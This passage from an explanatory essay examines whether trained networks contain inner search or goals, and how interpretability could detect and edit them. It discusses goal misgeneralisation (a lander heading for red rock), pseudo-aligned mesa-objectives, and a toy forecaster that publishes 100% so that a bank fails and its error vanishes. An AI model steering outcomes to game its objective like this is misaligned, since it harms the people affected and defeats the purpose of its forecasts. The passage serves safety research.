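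*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that a short program can be extremely slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is one of the shortest sorting programs, but it needs over 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items. A human programmer may accept a slow program because it is easy to write, but a network has to produce its output with a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov imagines a network that runs 50 steps in sequence, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, for a total of 5 billion. If evaluating one candidate took 5 million of these operations, the network could evaluate at most 1,000 candidates, with no computation left for proposing good ones. He thinks a large collection of heuristics could well be a better use of the same computation.

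The compression argument therefore depends on training's bias towards simplicity being a bias towards short descriptions. Ordinary training doesn't reduce the number of weights in the network. A commenter on Vendrov's post argued that simple behaviour is still more likely, because more settings of the weights produce it. Vendrov replied that gradient descent favours functions that are small by a different mathematical measure, and that such functions need not have short descriptions. His example was a model that is just a large grid of numbers, which usually has no description shorter than the grid itself. The commenter's argument works only if many different settings of the weights lead to roughly the same behaviour.

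The argument also needs a premise about cost, that a useful search, perhaps one like Wentworth's planner, fits into the network's fixed budget.

Vendrov's reply assumes that the task contains regularities that rules can exploit with little computation. He accepts that randomly generated mazes may lack them. In such mazes, a network might have no better use for its computation than search, and a preference for simplicity could then favour search. His claim is only about search, so training might still produce a controller that represents a target and steers towards it, as a thermostat does.

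Vendrov thinks humans support the compression argument less than they seem to. Evolution has to fit the instructions for a brain into a relatively small genome, which favours short descriptions, while today's networks have far more weights than they need. The arithmetic results are also relevant, because addition has a short exact method, the one children learn. If the bag of heuristics fully explains how models add, training found a long list of rules and missed the short method, at least in models that treat each number as a single unit. If the clock account is right, training found a compact method, but it is a calculation rather than a search.

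### Harm without search

A network that contains no search can still act competently and cause harm. Matthew Barnett gives the example of an agent that learns to land a spacecraft in a simple video game, where the landing pad is always red during training. The agent learns a set of heuristics for different situations and a switch that selects among them. If the red ground is below and to the left, it fires one combination of thrusters, and if the craft is falling too fast, it fires another. The agent has no representation of the goal of landing on the pad and doesn't compare possible flights.

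Now suppose the pad is grey and there is a patch of red rock nearby. The same rules will bring the craft down smoothly on the rock. The agent still flies well but heads for the wrong target, as in the red-door maze. A pseudo-aligned agent, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, would wreck the craft in the same way, but this agent isn't pseudo-aligned because it has only a behavioural objective and no mesa-objective.

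It is less certain how far the example extends to more capable systems. A lander with fixed rules would probably fail at a new obstacle, like the rule-following maze agent at an unfamiliar wall. Barnett thinks even a very complex agent could work by switching between heuristics, though some of those heuristics might involve search. In that case, the agent could have several local objectives and no overall one.

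Millidge expects amortised systems to be much safer than powerful direct optimisers, because their behaviour in new situations should stay close to their earlier behaviour. But similar behaviour is safe only if it has similar results in the new situation. The lander fires the same thrusters in response to the same patterns of red as before, and crashes because the red now means something else.

The mistake is also harder to catch because the lander doesn't search. A developer who inspected a planner might find "red ground" stored as its goal and see the problem before the flight. In the lander, the preference for red is spread over many rules about thrusters, each of which worked well in training. The developer would have to notice that all of them depend on colour, or think to test the lander with a pad that isn't red.

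## What separates an agent from a non-agentic optimiser

Barnett's lander heads for a target without optimising anything, whereas some small networks run what looks like an optimisation procedure but have no target in the world. These networks are transformers, the type behind most language models, trained on simple number problems. A prompt might contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3, and the network has to supply the output. Each prompt follows a different rule, so the network can't just memorise one rule during training and has to work out each prompt's rule from the examples. Researchers call this ability in-context learning.

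*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer can use gradient descent to fit a second, implicit model to the examples in its prompt. This model, here just the slope of a line, changes from layer to layer while the network's own weights stay fixed.

### A gradient step in one attention layer

Suppose the rule is $y = wx$ and the network has to find $w$. With $N$ examples, the usual measure of error is

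$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2.$$

One step of gradient descent from $w = 0$, with step size $\eta$, gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a new input $x_q$ is then

$$w_1 x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i x_q).$$

A linear attention layer can compute the right-hand side directly. It multiplies each value by its score, without the exponentials of ordinary attention. Here the score of an example is $x_i x_q$ and its value is $y_i$.

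With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input 3 and a step size of 0.2, the loss has a slope of −5 at $w = 0$, so gradient descent moves $w$ to 1 and predicts 3. The attention layer gives the two examples scores of $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$. It multiplies each score by that example's output and adds the results, $3 \times 2 + 6 \times 4 = 30$, then multiplies by $\eta/N = 0.1$ to get the same prediction, 3.

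In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the layer also subtracts from each example's output what the new rule predicts for it. This leaves 1 and 2 in place of 2 and 4. The next layer applies the same arithmetic to these remainders and adds the result to the prediction:

| Layers | Implied $w$ | Remainders | Error $L(w)$ | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2, 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1.25 | 3 |
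| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5, 1 | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.08 | 5.25 |

The prediction approaches the correct answer, 6, exactly as it would under gradient descent, although the network never stores $w$ itself.

### What trained networks do

This only shows that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear rules, with ten examples in each prompt and ten numbers in each input. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions were almost identical to those of a layer whose weights they had set by hand to carry out one gradient step.

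Different algorithms can produce similar predictions, so they also compared the weights. After correcting for differences in scale, they found that the trained weights matched the hand-set ones, and that a layer with the average of the two sets worked just as well. Both layers also got worse to the same degree when the inputs were larger than any in training. This is useful evidence that the trained layer had learned the same method, because a layer that had learned a different one would probably have failed differently.

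The evidence is weaker for networks closer to real language models. Five-layer networks did better than five steps of plain gradient descent. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, but only after von Oswald and colleagues tuned ten extra numbers, and averaging the weights no longer worked. Networks with ordinary attention matched gradient descent less closely. When each input and its output came as separate tokens, a two-layer network achieved only what one gradient step would, apparently because its first layer joined the pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

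*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that a single linear attention layer reaches its lowest possible loss on this kind of data by carrying out one gradient step. Any training procedure that succeeds will therefore produce a layer that does this, so the single-layer result is weak evidence that training tends to produce optimisers in general.

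Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimisers. The label fits a stack of layers better than a single layer. A single layer resembles Gauss–Jordan elimination because it applies a fixed formula and never compares two values of $w$. In a stack, the remainders measure how badly the current $w$ fits, and each layer uses them to improve $w$, so the stack is as much of a search as gradient descent is.

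But even the stack fails Flint's criterion. If someone resets the prediction in the table to 0 after the first layer, later layers add 1.5, then 0.75 and so on, and the total approaches 3 instead of 6. Flint's square-root program would have recovered, but the stack doesn't because its layers use only the remainders, which the reset doesn't change.

### Where agency begins

However one classifies the stack, it isn't an agent. Its objective compares candidate rules with the numbers in the prompt:

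$$w^* = \arg\min_w L(w;\ \text{prompt}), \qquad \text{output} = w^* x_q.$$

An agent in state $s$ chooses an action by a different kind of calculation:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, U(s').$$

Here $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ will lead to state $s'$, and $U(s')$ is how good that state is. The agent's objective scores states of the world, and the agent picks its output because of the states the output will bring about. Real agents may only approximate this sum. The car's route planner scores real journeys, but it isn't an agent because the effects of displaying a route don't influence which route it chooses.

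An agent can also have an objective about predictions. Suppose a program publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and its objective is to minimise the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The bank has a 30% chance of failing if the forecast is below 50%, but a higher forecast makes depositors panic and the bank certain to fail. A program that estimates the risk from the bank's accounts publishes 30%, and its expected error is $0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$. A program that takes into account the effects of its forecast publishes 100%, which causes the bank to fail and makes the error zero.

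Both programs minimise prediction error, but only the one that publishes 100% is an agent. The distinction depends on whether a program takes its output's effects on the world into account when selecting that output. The regression network's calculation doesn't represent what anyone will do with its answer.

### Explaining behaviour by goals

Most definitions of agency don't refer to a system's internal computation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative is to predict its behaviour from its physical make-up or from how it was designed to work. In Dennett's view, it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

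*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain a falling stone more easily than a desire to reach the ground, which would still leave its parabolic path to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The intentional stance suits the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, even when it plays without any search, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. Under definitions based on internal mechanism, the same network could be a heuristic system.

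Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a probability. They compare two families of explanation. A *device* explanation maps inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* explanation names a goal and derives the outputs from it. If $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the probabilities that each family gives to the observed actions, and neither family has a head start, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

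One experiment compared device and agent explanations for the movements of a triangle on a grid containing four coloured balloons. In a device explanation, each move depends on the previous move and whatever is in the cell ahead. In an agent explanation, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons but makes some mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. The odds also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest path was 36.

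The result depends on which explanations the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent explanation was much better if agents could change goals, but the device explanation was better if each agent had to keep a single goal. A triangle that turned at every wall was classified as a device, but "avoid walls" wasn't among the four permitted goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

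### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system does. If a rock is exactly the right size to block a pipe, the method could mistakenly count it as an agent because it is ideally placed to stop the water, even though the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines an agent as something that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects.

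Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

while choosing left gives it only 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, left becomes the better choice. Left is also better if the cheese stays where it was but the ice now sends the mouse the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch in both cases once it has learned about the change, for example over many trials.

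Kenton and colleagues add checks that distinguish what an agent wants from what only helps it get there. In the first, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese. In the second, the experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. If the mouse still changes its choice whenever the cheese moves, it isn't doing so to get the cheese.

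From such experiments, their algorithm identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that its output is correct if every agent makes the best possible choice after every intervention and the experimenter can set up any fixed relation between a variable and its causes. These are strong assumptions, and few experiments on a trained network would satisfy them all, but the basic test is still useful.

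Of the two bank forecasters, only the one that published 100% is an agent by this test. If depositors stop reading the forecasts, it should switch to 30% once it learns of this, whereas the other publishes 30% either way. The regression network is not an agent either, because its answer depends on the examples in its prompt and not on what people do with the answer.

Kenton and colleagues don't count an ordinary thermostat as an agent, because it doesn't adapt when someone replaces the heater with a cooler. They do count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. For the same reason, they count the process of training a reinforcement-learning network as an agent, but generally not the finished network, because its policy is frozen.

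Frozen weights don't prove that a network isn't an agent, however. A planner like the one in the corridor robot can choose different moves when it receives a new map, without any change to its program. So it matters whether the finished network can detect that its actions now have different effects. To test whether a network is an agent, a tester should supply that information through its inputs and see whether it adapts.

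### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's idea but replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. The score is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The goal is a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a number.

To make predictions from a goal, they need a model of how competent the system is. For a single decision in situation $s$, they use

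$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliably the system picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it makes fewer mistakes. Among all policies that do equally well on $U$, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. If the system's actual policy is $\pi$ and it chooses among $k$ options, its maximum-entropy goal-directedness is

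$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right].$$

For a series of decisions, one adds up the corresponding terms.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model predicts "towards" with probability 0.8, and its average score is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing scores $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, so the difference is 0.19. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, the difference is 0.69, the most that one choice between two options allows. The difference is also 0.69 for a mouse that always goes away from the cheese, because $\beta$ can be negative.

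The score also falls when a goal becomes easier to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested this by enlarging the goal area in a small grid with a cliff. Policies that were optimal for the larger goal scored lower on it, because more policies can reach a large area, so success is weaker evidence of trying. When the researchers instead searched for the goal that best predicted the policies' behaviour, the score stayed high, because the policies still headed for the nearest goal squares.

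Under this measure, a system has zero goal-directedness towards any variable it can't affect, which helps to distinguish agents from non-agentic optimisers. The regression network therefore scores zero for the true answer to its problem, because its prediction doesn't change that answer. But the prediction does change the size of the network's error, so an accurate network could score highly for keeping that error small. The score can therefore separate predictors from agents only if the tester leaves out variables like this error. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, every policy that always acts the same way in the same situation is as goal-directed as possible towards its own actions. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little.

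A low score can also mislead if the tester leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns. And the score covers only the situations in the test, so it can't distinguish a real goal from one that happened to coincide with it there, like the red doors in the maze. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that understanding a network's algorithm might solve both problems, though in 2024 they found behavioural methods more practical.

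### Several goals for the same behaviour

Even perfect knowledge of behaviour leaves the goal open, because a goal predicts actions only in combination with a way of choosing them. At least three explanations fit the mouse that always goes towards the cheese:

| Goal | How the mouse chooses | Predicted move |
|---|---|---|
| Get the cheese | Takes the best option | Towards the cheese |
| Avoid the cheese | Takes the worst option | Towards the cheese |
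| None: every outcome is worth 0 | Follows a fixed rule | Towards the cheese |

The last row of the table can always be applied, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites this early result about inverse reinforcement learning.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that simplicity alone is not enough to choose between explanations once the agent may be irrational. The mouse shows part of the difficulty. The explanation that it is trying to avoid cheese but chooses badly differs from the obvious one by two minus signs, so it is hardly any longer.

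More varied tests can't distinguish these two explanations either, because a system that takes the worst option for the reversed goal makes the same moves in every environment as one that takes the best option for the original goal. Looking inside the system might not help much, as Filan's program with the misleading labels showed. But the ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the mouse, because both explanations lead to the same predictions.

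Other ambiguities do matter. The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time may always want the cheese but make a mistake on one trial in five, or it may choose perfectly but want something in the other square on one trial in five. Training it to make fewer mistakes would make it go for the cheese more often in the first case and would change nothing in the second. Anyone who plans to make a system more capable therefore needs to know which parts of its behaviour are mistakes, and its past choices may not show this.

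### What a general agent must know about its world

An agent's behaviour reveals more about what it knows than about what it wants, at least if the agent can pursue many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of a sufficiently general agent are enough to work out how its environment responds to actions.

They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can observe every state and can reach any state from any other. The probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ stays fixed over time. The agent receives a goal, such as "reach state A, then state B", and a goal may offer alternatives, such as "do this or that". The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the greatest number of steps in any of its alternatives. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance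 of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 when the agent pushes it, and an experimenter wants to estimate this probability by watching the agent. The experimenter gives the agent the goal of pushing the door ten times and having it open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The agent must commit to one of the two with its first action. The door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times. A perfect agent therefore switches its bet from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ goes from 2 to 3, and the experimenter takes 3 out of 10, or 0.3, as the estimate.

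With goals of greater depth, the estimate $\hat P$ gets closer to the true probability $P$:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the door, with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.068 at a depth of 101 and 0.0068 at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have learned its environment accurately if it meets the condition for deep enough goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the method recovers nothing from agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can perform perfectly even though its choices are consistent with any values of the probabilities.

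The method also recovered probabilities that were accurate on average from agents that broke its assumptions. These agents, tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, each failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The original proof requires an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation and sees the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both conditions. An agent allowed to fail 50% of the time could toss a coin for every bet and pursue whichever side came up, so its choices would reveal nothing about what it had learned. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 50%, which forces the agent to favour the better side whenever the difference between the two is large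 enough.

Cifuentes also weakens the generality requirement. The bet on ten pushes has 1,024 alternatives, one for each possible sequence of the door opening or staying shut. In a new version of the proof, goals with only two alternatives are enough.

The theorem places no condition on how the agent works. A table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy its assumptions, although the table would never predict anything. Richens and colleagues accept this in general terms. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. They recover the world model from the policy, whereas an interpretability researcher would have to find a transition model in the activations.

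Finding a world model in a network doesn't show that the network has goals. Othello-GPT, for example, has a model of its board but isn't an agent. However, an inaccurate world model would limit how well a network could pursue long-term goals across many situations.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent depends on choices the observer makes, which they collectively call a reference frame. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. In their view, whether a system meets each condition depends on the reference frame.

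An agent's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it. Similarly, one could draw the boundary of a learning system around a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues concede about their own method. It is also hard to say which goals are meaningful, since even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be described as wanting 20 degrees.

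Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They argue persuasively that some choices are unavoidable. Flint's criterion required similar choices, and Orseau and colleagues' triangle was classified as an agent instead of a device once the observer allowed for changes of goal. But Abel and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary. They mention that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, and by that standard some frames are better than others.

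Adaptation is the hardest condition to apply to a trained network. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so it never adapts if adapting means changing the mapping from inputs to outputs. But if any change of output in response to a new input counts, nearly every network adapts, including the one that fits a line to its prompt. Kenton and colleagues' test needs a criterion between these two, a change of output in response to new information about what the output will cause. Once an experimenter has specified the network's boundary, the information and the effects, the result no longer depends on the observer.

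## What interpretability would have to show

A large enough lookup table could pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, so anyone who wants to tell a planner from a table or a set of rules has to look inside the network and decide beforehand what would count as finding a planner. The definitions of search, retargetability and agency suggest six findings that would count, but this list is a synthesis, not a published standard.

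1. *Alternatives*: the network represents more than one option for the same input.
2. *Consequences*: it represents what those options would lead to.
3. *A common standard*: it scores the options on one scale, by one criterion.
4. *Control*: the scores determine which option becomes the output.
5. *An editable goal*: someone can find the criterion inside the network and change it, and the network then pursues the new goal as competently as the old one.
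6. *Breadth*: all this holds across many inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

To show that a network searches internally, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, researchers would have to find that it represents alternatives, evaluates them by a common standard, and uses the results to control its output. Whether it also represents the consequences of its actions bears on whether it is an agent. Researchers could test for retargetability inside the network by editing its representation of a goal and checking whether its behaviour shifts towards the new goal.

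### Tests, and what could pass them by accident

Suppose a network steers a robot through mazes to an exit, and the robot has reached a fork where both branches lead there.

To look for alternatives, a researcher could train one probe to read the left-hand route from the activations and another to read the right-hand route. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives three conditions, taken from earlier work by Harding, for saying that activations represent something. The activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the activations misrepresent it. Probes test only the first condition. To test the second, the researcher could erase the information about the left-hand route, which should make the robot choose worse at forks. To test the third, they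 could copy in activations from a maze where the left branch is a dead end, which should make the robot avoid a left branch that is open.

An optimiser's alternatives need not all be present at the same time. In the stack of attention layers that carries out gradient descent, each layer improves the one candidate rule it receives from the layer before, so someone who examined a single layer would see only one candidate. A heuristic system can also contain several options at once. For example, the bag of heuristics for arithmetic can support 158, 168 and 178 together without checking any of them.

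A probe may well find a robot's future position in the activations of a network that predicts nothing. If the network follows fixed habits, its present activations largely determine where the robot will be in five moves. A better experiment would use the branch that the robot doesn't take. The researcher would check whether the activations encode where that branch leads, then edit them so that the branch seems to reach the exit sooner. If the robot now takes it, the network was probably using a prediction.

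To test whether a network compares options by a common standard, researchers could improve one branch in unrelated ways, such as shortening it or removing a hazard, and check whether the same internal quantity rises each time. They should also check for circular preferences, because no single criterion can produce those. The output layer of any classifier passes the first check even if the network has no common standard, because it puts every possible answer on one scale regardless of how the earlier layers arrived at the scores. The quantity therefore has to appear before the output, attached to options that the network hasn't yet chosen between.

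Swapping the scores of the two branches, with everything else unchanged, tests whether the scores control the robot's choice. If they do, the robot should change branch. If it doesn't, the scores may be a by-product, or later layers may override them. A set of rules could also pass this test. Suppose the switch in Barnett's lander picks the manoeuvre whose condition is most strongly met. Swapping the strength of "falling too fast" with that of "red ground to the left" would change which thrusters fire, although neither signal evaluates a possible flight.

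To show that the network has an editable goal, a researcher would find where it stores the exit's location, replace that with another location, and check whether the robot reaches the new location as reliably as it reached the exit, including by routes it has never taken. The rule in the five-cell corridor passes this test easily because its goal is a single stored number.

Showing breadth means repeating these experiments in larger mazes, mazes with loops and mazes with unfamiliar obstacles. The experiments are most useful where a plausible rule and a search would choose differently. The robot that turns round at every block would pass the test in every ring with one blocked link unless the tester counted its moves. The result may be a proportion, since a network could search at some forks and rely on rules at others.

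A rule that passes one test will often fail another. For example, the corridor rule has an editable goal but no alternatives, while the arithmetic heuristics have alternatives but no predicted consequences. The case for a planner is therefore much stronger if several findings concern the same part of the network on the same inputs.

### Editing the goal of a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) came close to showing an editable goal. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which has 3.5 million weights and steers an agent through a maze to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the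 corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

Mini and colleagues could predict the network's choice at the fork with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, one of which was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. An agent that planned the shortest route would have no reason to use this distance, because it has to walk round the walls. The result fits a network that is more attracted to cheese when it is close in a straight line, but it is only slight evidence against planning, since accuracy without that distance is still 81.7%.

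About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers looked at the grids and found 11 channels in which high values marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choices mainly through the position of the cheese, at least at forks.

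The difference was much smaller when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Activations from mazes with the cheese in a random place changed the probabilities of moves by 1.26%, and those from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. So the 11 channels matter more than most, but they seem to carry information besides the cheese's location.

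Next came the edits. The researchers set a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to a high value. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and scored the direct route to it by

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

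where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of making the correct move at step $i$ of a route with $t$ steps. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 after an edit to one channel and 0.695 after edits to all 11. These scores are less impressive than they look. If every correct move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole route without a slip only about 1.3% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour.

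Putting real cheese on the target square redirected the agent better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The agent was also still drawn to the top right-hand corner after the edits. It was hardest to redirect to squares far from the route to that corner, and it sometimes ignored the edited activation just as it sometimes ignored cheese.

Another experiment suggests what the edits were altering. The researchers recorded the network's activations for a maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference. Subtracting this difference while the agent was in the maze made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the difference measured how much the network favours cheese, adding it ought to have made the agent more likely to head for the cheese, unless that tendency was already as strong as it could be. In most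 of the examples they show, subtracting the difference had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

The edits therefore seem to have changed where the network registers the cheese, not what it pursues. Similarly, a taxi driver who hears that the station has moved will drive to a different place but still be trying to reach the station. To show that the goal itself can be edited, someone would have to make the network seek something other than cheese while the cheese is still visible and the network still registers its location correctly.

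The experiments also don't show that the network compares routes. Its mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The agent has to find the branch that leads to the cheese, but it never has to choose the better of two routes. A rule that follows corridors towards high values in the cheese channels might respond to the edits in the same way. The study does establish that part of the network's apparent goal can be located inside it, and that people can use that part to steer the agent without retraining it.

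### Retargeting the search

Wentworth has proposed a far more ambitious use of an editable goal. Researchers would find the general-purpose search inside a trained network, locate the input that sets its target, and replace that target with one people want. The network would keep its skills, and its developers would no longer have to worry that training had given it the wrong mesa-objective. They would still have to decide what they want and express it in terms the network represents.

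One critic objected that a search such as A\* contains its goal in two places, the target and the heuristic $h$ that estimates the remaining distance. Suppose a planner stands in cell 500 of a 1,000-cell corridor, with its goal in cell 1,000, and $h$ is a stored table of every cell's distance to cell 1,000. Someone changes the goal to cell 1 but leaves the table alone. The planner explores cells with the lowest $f = g + h$ first, where $g$ is the distance from the start. Every cell to its right has $f = 500$, but cell 499, the first step towards the new goal, has $f = 1 + 501 = 502$. The planner therefore explores all 500 cells on its right before taking that step. It eventually reaches cell 1 after examining 1,000 cells instead of 500, but a network limited to 600 evaluations per output would fail.

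Wentworth answered that a planner can derive its heuristics by relaxing the problem. Straight-line distance, for example, is a usable heuristic for any pair of points in a maze. Such heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal, so they still work when the goal changes.

The critic then asked why training would keep the heuristics so general. If a network only ever pursues one goal, heuristics specific to that goal would be more efficient. Wentworth replied that a search which runs itself on subproblems is constantly given new targets, even if its final goal never changes. Retargeting it would only require replacing the outermost target. The critic agreed that this design was plausible and that retargeting might work on it, but still expected real systems to depend mostly on skills tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

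This disagreement is partly about where good plans come from. The critic could imagine a network that compares ten plans, or a million, but thought that most of the work would be coming up with them. If a network proposes ten plans and all ten serve the old goal, giving it a new target only makes it pick the least bad one. Another participant pointed out that selection still helps a lot once the proposals are decent. For example, if plan quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 plans is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. But selection helps a retargeted network only if it proposes plans that suit the new goal.

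The maze network gives the critic some support. Editing one activation redirected the agent, but this worked least reliably for places far from the route to its old goal. However, there is no evidence that this network searches, so the result is only weak evidence against a proposal about networks that do.

### Searches that are hard to recognise

Retargeting a search requires finding it first. NicholasKees and janus explain why that could be difficult even with good tools. Strong chess players remember a common arrangement of pawns as one unit, and they recognise patterns such as a pin anywhere on the board. This greatly narrows the space of possibilities by leaving out most of the ways the pieces could be arranged. The players' advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly.

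A network that searched in such a compressed space would hold its candidates in some form other than moves or board positions, perhaps as something like "respond to the pin" in a code of its own. The more it compressed its candidates, the fewer regularities the code would have and the more it would look like noise. A researcher probing for moves might then find nothing. The same could happen if the network searched over constraints, because its candidates would not be solutions.

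A positive result from a probe can mislead too. Probes trained on the chess program AlphaZero seem to detect how safe the king is. NicholasKees and janus note that such a probe could instead be detecting something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces left on the board. Interventions help distinguish these possibilities, but it isn't clear how to make a network treat the king as safe without altering everything else that depends on the king's position.

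A transformer can't reuse a layer within one forward pass, so someone looking for a single evaluator might instead find several partial ones.

Hudson, who wrote the more sceptical sequel, thinks that a network with a limited number of steps can only approximate a search, using a series of heuristics. If so, the objective may not be stored anywhere. A chess network, for example, might have learned rules for proposing developing moves, discarding moves that lose a piece and preferring positions with a safe king. These rules would all favour winning because training kept the ones that did. A researcher could describe every rule correctly and find no representation of winning to read or edit.

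Hudson suggests looking for the individual steps of a search, such as generating, eliminating or scoring options, instead of the whole search. These steps are more precisely defined than search, and researchers could watch them appear during training. But the steps can be hard to tell apart. Merging two options has the same result as modifying the first and eliminating the second, so researchers may correctly describe what happened on one input without being able to predict what the network will do on the next. Hudson doubts that the project is worth the effort if most learned searches turn out to have no consistent objective.

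Three of the six findings (alternatives, consequences and a common standard) are steps of this kind, and a researcher need not establish them all in one experiment. An objective spread through the heuristics is a more serious obstacle. There would be no editable goal, and the common standard would only summarise what many rules tend to favour.

### Several algorithms for one network

Even an explanation that passes its tests may have rivals that pass them equally well. The argument runs as follows:

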